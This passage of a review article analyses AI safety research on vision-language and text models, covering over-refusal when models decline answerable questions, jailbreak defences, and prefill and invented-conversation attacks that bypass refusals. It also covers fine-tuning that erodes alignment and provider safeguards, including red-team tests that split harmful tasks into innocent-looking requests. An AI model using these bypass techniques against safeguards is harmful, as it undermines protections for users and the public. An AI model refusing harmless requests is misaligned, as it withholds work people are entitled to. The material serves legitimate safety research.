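Suppose the captioned request sits at −2 along $s$, on the unsafe side, and the image moves it to +1. ShiftDC subtracts 3 along $s$ and leaves everything else the image contributed unchanged. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. ECSO is an existing defence that turns the image into a caption.

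| Attack | No defence | ECSO | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| generated picture | 45.4% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| writing in the image | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| both | 70.5% | 48.8% | 43.6% |
| FigStep | 62.4% | 9.7% | 8.5% |

ShiftDC was only slightly safer than ECSO but preserved much more of the model's general ability. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.5 without a defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with ECSO.

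The formula may explain why the safety results are so close. After the correction, the activation has the same position along $s$ as that of the captioned request, so ShiftDC takes its information about danger from the caption. Zou and colleagues found that safe and unsafe requests were easy to separate again after the correction, but this doesn't show that the original image activations contained the missing information.

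The averages in the first three rows cover 13 kinds of request. For eight of them, including fraud and malware, ShiftDC cut the average success rate of attacks that put writing in the image from 53% to 10%. Assuming the averages weight all 13 equally, the rate for the other five, which include political lobbying and legal advice, fell only from about 96% to 88%. ShiftDC reactivates refusals learned from text, so it can't help much with requests that the text model rarely refuses.

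The claim that images make requests look safer doesn't hold for every model. Three of the five models that Zou and colleagues tested gave harmful answers slightly less often with a generated picture than with plain text. In Zhang and colleagues' later tests, adding a blank image led to stricter behavior in more settings than it led to looser behavior. MMAligner is based on a similar claim, so it may work better for some models than others.

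Zou and colleagues also measured the effect of a defensive prompt that tells the model to check the image carefully. The prompt pushed the activations of both safe and unsafe requests towards the unsafe side, which could explain why such prompts often cause over-refusal.

### The gap between image and text vectors

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* examines a possible source of the problem, the distance between visual tokens and word vectors. Across five models, two of them versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a measure of this distance correlated at 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 18% of the time.

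The same researchers provide better evidence by changing the gap. Before training, they added a penalty to the loss that teaches the connector to match images with captions. For $m$ visual tokens $v_a$ and $n$ text tokens $u_b$, the penalty is the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a-u_b\|^2$$

The ReGap method needs no safety data. On a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 44.8%. The underlying text model, without images, had a rate of 12.4%, so ReGap closed about 15% of the gap between the two models. Scores on each of ten general tests changed by less than 3 points.

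The effect depended heavily on the attack. Unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0% for harmful prompts with related photographs, but only from 59.0% to 58.8% for FigStep, where the image contains the request as text. Other models improved more. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.5% to 30.6% on ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% on MiniGPT-4, though the MiniGPT-4 figure covers fewer tests. Combining ReGap with a more robust image encoder lowered LLaVA's average to 33.5%. The gap therefore seems to be one cause of unsafe answers, but probably not the main one for this LLaVA model.

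### Declining to answer despite visual evidence

In August 2026, Gupta and Chakraborty studied the opposite failure, in which caution stops a model from giving a harmless answer. They asked three vision-language models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not visible. The instruction raised the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from zero to 28–56%, depending on the benchmark.

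To check whether the image still affected the model, the researchers corrupted the image and measured how much the score of the first word of the original answer changed. The score remained sensitive to the image even when the model declined, but in those cases the first word was part of the refusal. The test therefore shows that the image influenced the decision to decline, without showing that the correct answer was available.

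Changing the activations gives more direct evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty computed a direction from the difference in activations between declined and answered questions, then suppressed it while keeping the cautious instruction. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Benchmark | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2, everyday scenes | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
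| GQA, relations between objects | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |

Suppressing the direction brought back many correct answers, so the model had often declined despite having enough visual information. Strengthening it raised the share of declined VQA-v2 questions to 45%. But on GQA and POPE, suppressing the direction added more wrong answers than correct ones. Much of the caution was therefore justified, and Gupta and Chakraborty's description of the increase in errors as modest doesn't fit these two benchmarks.

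These requests were harmless, and the activations involved in admitting uncertainty may differ from those involved in refusing harmful requests. But the experiment shows that a refusal is poor evidence that a model couldn't interpret the picture.

### What changes after a prefill

Kwon's July 2026 study looked for a similar separation between registering harm and refusing in text-only models. The main experiments used four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Prefilling the response with a short phrase of agreement cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

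A probe at the end of the prompt still rated those requests as harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered after the prefill, 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without one, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill could not have changed these scores, because the models process text from left to right and the answer cannot affect activations already computed for the prompt. But the scores do show that the model complied even with requests that its activations clearly represented as harmful.

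Harm still had some influence when the prefill was less committal. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and depending on the layer, a refused request had a 63–72% chance of scoring higher on the probe than an answered one. A strong prefill seems to outweigh the harm signal without erasing it.

Kwon then tested where in the answer a stronger harm signal would restore refusal. Adding the harm direction throughout the prefill and the first 18 generated tokens restored refusal in 41% of cases. Adding it only to the first half restored refusal in 42%, while adding it to the second half at double strength did so in 6%. In a related test, random directions of the same size restored refusal in an average of 14% of cases, so the harm direction had a real but limited effect.

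Kwon got better results with a fuller signal, the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. Adding this difference to the early part of new prefilled answers restored refusal in 74% of cases, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. On harmless requests, the refusal rate rose only from 12% to 18%.

The prefill keeps influencing the answer partly through attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Blocking attention to the prefill early in the answer raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt resulted in a rate of 1%.

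Kwon repeated this test on the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety tuning. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The prefill therefore works largely through a model's general tendency to continue the text it is given, as Lyu and colleagues' explanation of shallow tuning would predict, and doesn't need to switch off a special safety mechanism.

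Kwon disabled each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads in turn, and the refusal rate did not change. Refusal is lost near the start of the answer, but the loss has no equally clear location in the network. Kwon did not test individual neurons outside the attention heads, so a small group of them could still affect refusal.

A provider could run a probe on the prompt, which a prefill can't alter. In Kwon's tests, the probe caught all the attacked requests without flagging any ordinary ones. But harmful requests from another dataset scored only 0.49 on average, and the probe flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It also has no such protection against attacks that change the prompt, including its image.

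### What different training methods leave behind

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared how three training methods affect a model's refusal circuit, the set of components that produce its refusals. They trained three pretrained text-only models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with supervised examples that included reasoning, and with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of answers. The table shows how often jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded, followed by the share of harmless requests the models refused.

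| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained only | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| supervised, with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection on all three models, but each ORPO-trained model refused about a third of the harmless requests. The training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method. Both supervised versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset. ORPO needed paired answers, so it used a differently constructed set of 11,179 prompts.

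The refusal directions left by ORPO and ordinary supervised tuning were more similar to each other than to the one left by training with reasoning. To find the circuits involved in refusal, Nguyen and colleagues exchanged activations between runs on harmful and harmless requests and measured how much each exchange affected refusal. In Llama, one attention head strongly suppressed refusal after ordinary supervised tuning, with an effect of −0.33, compared with −0.15 after ORPO. In Gemma, both methods spread the effects across many components. In Qwen, the feed-forward layers mattered more than attention after all three kinds of training.

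These details are less certain than the attack rates. Resampling the requests considerably changed the ranking of Gemma's components for both ordinary supervised tuning and ORPO. Repeating a run with the same Gemma checkpoint also changed its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts from refusal to compliance.

Changing the activations to correct a model's behaviour had very different side effects in Gemma and Llama. Pushing the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a slight rise in attack success. Pushing the ORPO version of Llama towards refusal cut its score on a small knowledge test from 28.5% to 11.5%, and a stronger push reduced the score to zero. Refusal and general ability appear to share more of the same activations in Llama than in Gemma, which makes refusal harder to adjust separately.

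Nguyen and colleagues did not test DPO, so any conclusion about it is an inference. The ORPO results make it plausible that training on preference pairs can produce much stronger refusal than imitation alone, while leaving a similar refusal direction and substantial over-refusal. But ORPO also includes a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, which standard DPO lacks. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that this term is important for recovery from a harmful opening. DPO could therefore leave a weaker refusal circuit than ORPO does, and the circuit would probably vary between models.

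### Further training on harmless examples

Jailbreaks test a model with fixed weights. But developers also adapt models to new tasks after safety tuning, which can change the weights enough to remove refusals, even unintentionally.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave two text-only models extra supervised safety tuning until the models answered none of the harmful requests in a test set. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless instructions. Attack success rose to between 60% and 86%, depending on the model and the amount of safety tuning. Without the extra safety tuning, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 6% to 75%.

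A few unusual examples may cause most of the damage. Guo and colleagues therefore selected the 100 examples whose training effects conflicted least with safety. In one comparison, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time after training on these examples, compared with 83% after training on random ones.

LoRA, which trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed, preserved safety better than full fine-tuning, especially at first. For the Llama model with the most safety tuning, attacks succeeded 11% of the time after training on 100 harmless examples with LoRA, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 31% and 68%.

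Guo and colleagues argue that the models still represent harm but no longer turn that information into a refusal. In one of their main results, copying the final-layer activation from the safe model restored 96.9% of that model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This is weak evidence that the final layer caused the problem, because the activation there almost completely determines the next word. Copying it should therefore have this effect wherever the damage occurred.

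The ease of repair is more informative. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology also reduced attack success, from 60% to 2% in one model. But Qi and colleagues found that refusal openings work on pretrained models too, so this drop doesn't show that the earlier safety tuning survived.

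The study lists DPO among the methods it covers, but its extra safety tuning used supervised examples, so it does not compare how well DPO and supervised safety tuning survive later training.

### Why unrelated training can reach safety

With billions of parameters, one might expect training on mathematics or writing to miss the few directions in parameter space that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how it could reach them anyway. They measure the loss of safety $L$ as the drop in the average log-probability of the desired safe answers. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters,

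$$L\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how sensitive those answers are to each direction of change.

The theory assumes that only a few directions are highly sensitive and that training initially moves almost perpendicular to them. It also assumes that the path then curves towards them, because the gradient changes as the parameters change. If $\gamma$ is the strength of this curving, the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$ after training time $t$. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

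$$L\gtrsim\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time then multiplies this lower bound by 16, so safety could appear stable and then deteriorate quickly. This argument is about further training after safety tuning, unlike the gradient arguments about shallow tuning.

The result applies only to the beginning of training, and only if all the assumptions hold. It doesn't prove that every kind of fine-tuning must damage safety. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the damage from full fine-tuning was often no greater after 5,000 examples than after 100, so the rapid early growth doesn't continue indefinitely.

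Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on text-only models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. A few directions did dominate the sensitivity measurements. With full fine-tuning, a score measuring the overlap between the weight changes and those directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly separate them. The experiments didn't measure the curving or check the fourth-power growth directly.

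### Narrow training on a vision-language model

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval tested further training on the vision-language model Gemma3-4B. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they used harmful data, training the model with LoRA on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it unrelated questions. A judge model rated three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers averaged the worst ratings.

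LoRA's rank sets the size of the add-on. At rank 128, the average score on questions with images was 70.71, compared with 1.37 for the original model. The average on text-only questions was 41.19. Doubling the rank to 256 raised the image score only slightly, to 71.38. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of answers that were harmful.

The difference between image and text scores is a good reason to include images when testing a model after fine-tuning, but the images may not be the only cause of that difference. The two tests used different questions, and all the harmful training examples contained images, so the image test was closer to the training data. Asking the same questions with and without relevant images would give a fairer comparison.

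Gulati and Raval also report that training on a mixture with only 10% harmful examples raised the image score to 39.12. They give the same score and margin of error for a model trained at rank 8 on harmful data alone, so one of the figures may be a copying error. An increase is plausible, but the size of the effect at 10% needs checking.

They tried to repair Gemma3-4B by training it on harmless answers and by pushing its activations away from the harmful behaviour. Training on harmless answers worked better, but neither method removed the misalignment completely. Guo and colleagues' models had recovered fully on the harmful-request test after a few safety examples. Those models refused less because of harmless training, whereas Gemma3-4B had learned harmful answers directly, so quick recovery from the first problem does not guarantee recovery from the second.

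## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on its own. In a product such as a chat app, the company running the model also controls its inputs and outputs. These controls can lower the attack success rate, so a low rate on a product doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed.

### The layers around a model

A company usually gives its model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Separate filters can check both requests and answers. Google's *Method*, a reference page for the Gemini API, describes safety settings that apply to both. Companies also monitor accounts and ban some of them, which makes it riskier to repeat an attack hundreds of times. They can refuse certain kinds of input altogether.

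Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one such filter in detail. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. To detect cyberattacks, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. In one test of software attacks, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 could do some of the work before being flagged.

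Safeguards outside the model can greatly change a result while the weights stay the same. Anthropic tested models that browse the web against malicious instructions hidden in pages, which the models saw as screenshots or text. Without safeguards, the models were about equally vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8. With the safeguards in use at the time, the rate was 6.5% for Mythos 5 but only 0.5% for Opus 4.8. An updated set of safeguards lowered Mythos 5's rate to 0%, but Anthropic developed it in response to these results and tested it on the same 129 scenarios, so the 0% may be optimistic.

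Defences outside the model could also help explain GPT-5's low attack success rate in MMJailBench. They could help explain proprietary models' low flip rates on moral questions too, though filters seem less likely to affect those. Layered defences can still fail. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reported a 52.8% success rate against commercial vision-language models that had them.

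### Who can write the start of an answer

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers use prefilling to skip introductions, enforce a format and keep the model in character during role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with a prefilled answer now returns an error, and developers should use the system prompt instead. The guide's entry on prefills gives no reason for the change.

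OpenAI doesn't allow prefills either. Kien Do, a developer at the security firm Trend Micro, quotes one of its engineers, who explained why on OpenAI's forum: "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training." A forum post is weaker evidence than a formal policy, but the explanation fits the experiments on shallow alignment.

Other providers still accept prefills. Qwen's *Partial mode* shows developers how to send Alibaba's service the beginning of an answer, such as half-written code, for the model to finish. When Do checked in 2026, Google's cloud service accepted prefills for Gemini but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o through a proxy, though OpenAI's own service did not. Whether an attacker can prefill a proprietary model may therefore depend on which company's service they use.

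No provider can stop people from prefilling an open-weight model's responses. Amazon Bedrock rejected Do's prefills to DeepSeek-R1, but anyone can download that model and run it with software that accepts prefills by default. Prefills worked very well on DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier tests of open-weight models.

Fable 5.2's API also returns an error if a caller tries to switch off the model's reasoning, but people who run GPT-OSS-120B themselves can bypass its reasoning. Doing so made prefills far more effective in the earlier tests.

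A caller can also invent earlier turns in which the model seems to have agreed to help. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a limit on some such edits. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the caller sends it back with each new message. If the caller has changed the earlier conversation, the API now returns an error. On Fable 5.2 this applies to every API account. Anthropic says this is meant to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Callers can still edit the conversation if they let the API drop the affected reasoning, so the rule probably does little to prevent jailbreaks.

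### Trend Micro's prefill test

Do also measured how often prefills worked, using 420 text-only attempts per model. The article mentions 11 models, but its results table lists ten. Seven of these accepted prefills, with success rates ranging from 0.5% (two successes) for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate for Claude 4 Sonnet was 8.3%. The interface blocked every attempt on the other three, so their 0% scores don't show how well the models' own tuning resists prefills.

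Trend Micro sells a scanner that includes this attack. The test also covered only malicious code and leaked system prompts, and the published results include no baseline without prefills. One published success is a one-line demonstration script that a model might well have written without the attack. Most of the successes came from attacks that also added an invented conversation in which the model had agreed to cooperate, so they don't show what a prefill can do alone.

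The percentages are averages over 14 versions of the attack. Someone who tried all 14 on the same request would probably succeed more often, so these figures aren't comparable with the near-100% rates that researchers found when they tried every kind of prefill on open-weight models. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gave in less often than Qwen3-32B (0.7% compared with 3.3%), which Do attributes to safety tuning. But these are different models, and the comparison rests on only 3 successful attacks for the first and 14 for the second.

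### One model with and without its system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic tested each publicly available model through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with a system prompt. The production filters were off in both cases. The table lists the API result first, then the claude.ai result.

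| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Self-harm conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | 60% → 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 69% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 63% → 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 58% → 100% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers to single harmful requests from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 200. It also moved Fable 5.1 from the worst score of the four on the API to a near tie for the best on claude.ai. Someone testing only the chat service would have missed the decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which matters to companies that build products on the API. Fable 5.1 was also weaker than Fable 5 in Franco's persuasion tests.

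Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail, framed as harm reduction. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use. Even so, a judge that looked only for a refusal at the start of the answer would have missed the practical detail that followed.

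These requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, but the overall results do not separate requests with images from those without. Neither of the two system cards has a section on harmful combinations of images and text. According to the September card, in conversations about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 was more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on a user's health when the user shared photographs of their body. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced this behaviour. Anthropic gives no rate for it, so it can't be compared with the attack success rates from image experiments.

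### Long conversations

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 99.3% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm safely, but only 60% of conversations on the subject appropriately. The two figures measure different things, because a conversation counted as appropriate only if every answer in it was. Reviewers also found weaknesses in answers that generally discouraged self-harm, such as telling users that it can bring relief, so the 40% of conversations that failed did not necessarily contain dangerous instructions.

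The margin of error on the 60% is also 14 percentage points, so the differences between the four models on the API may be noise. The improvement on claude.ai is too large to be noise. In conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1's score similarly rose from 84% to 100%.

In these tests, Anthropic has another Claude model play the user, following a persona and tactics written by its policy experts. The experts read some of the conversations and found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as a violent extremist after the user described the request as an academic or historical exercise. In a separate automated audit, Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

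These weaknesses are similar to those the persuasion experiments found in other models. Anthropic describes them as not pervasive but names sustained judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The simulated users also worked from written specifications, and a determined person might find arguments that the specifications don't include.

### Harmless requests that filters block

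The over-refusal rates in the table are far lower than those of many safety-tuned open-weight models, some of which refused a third or more of harmless requests. However, the test questions differ, and Anthropic's figures count only refusals by the model itself, not requests that a filter may block.

Fable 5's own over-refusal rate was at most 0.59%, but Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic expected the block to stop many legitimate users and accepted this so that it could release the model for other work. A biologist would have found the product very restrictive even though the model itself rarely refused harmless questions.

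Questions blocked by Fable 5's filters went to a less capable model, so many users still got an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. That figure covers all users and subjects, so it is a poor measure of how often the filters blocked harmless biology questions.

### How long the safeguards held

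Before Fable 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The June system card includes the institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks.

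Anthropic had expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The filters fell short of that on single questions but did better on long tasks, which the company considers more dangerous because they allow large-scale abuse. The institute warns against using the times it recorded to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

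Participants in a public contest had much less success. In about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, they found only two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task. But they attacked Opus 4.8 with similar filters, had no API access for automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The government testers' quick success suggests that the number of failed attempts is a poor guide to what skilled attackers with better tools can do.

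Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back after being blocked, completed 57% of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. This is good evidence that the newer safeguards work better, although it doesn't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's own refusals.

Before Fable 5.1's release, outside testers spent about 74 hours on it without getting a complete working attack from that model alone. In four sessions, they got one with help from a weaker model. They had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never gave Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have supplied similar material. The result suggests that refusals and filters both have difficulty with requests whose harmful purpose isn't visible.

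### Looking for the effect of tuning

Even with every filter off, a product test can't show how much preference tuning contributed to a model's refusals. Anthropic reports that it pays people to choose between answers, among other tasks, but in its brief account of training it doesn't explain how much those choices affect safety. Products also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months. It also regularly updates its tests, so scores for the same model can differ between system cards.

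The closest thing to a comparison with an untuned model is Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns, which included a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 with less training to avoid harm. That version met 67.1% of the criteria for success in a campaign to discourage voting and 46.8% in one to divide the public. The finished model refused both tasks almost immediately.

Safety training as a whole therefore made a very large difference to how the model responded to these requests. But the helpful-only version had already gone through other training after pretraining, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the other methods. The test also measured what the model could do when it didn't refuse, and nobody tried to persuade the finished model to comply, prefill its answer or change an image.
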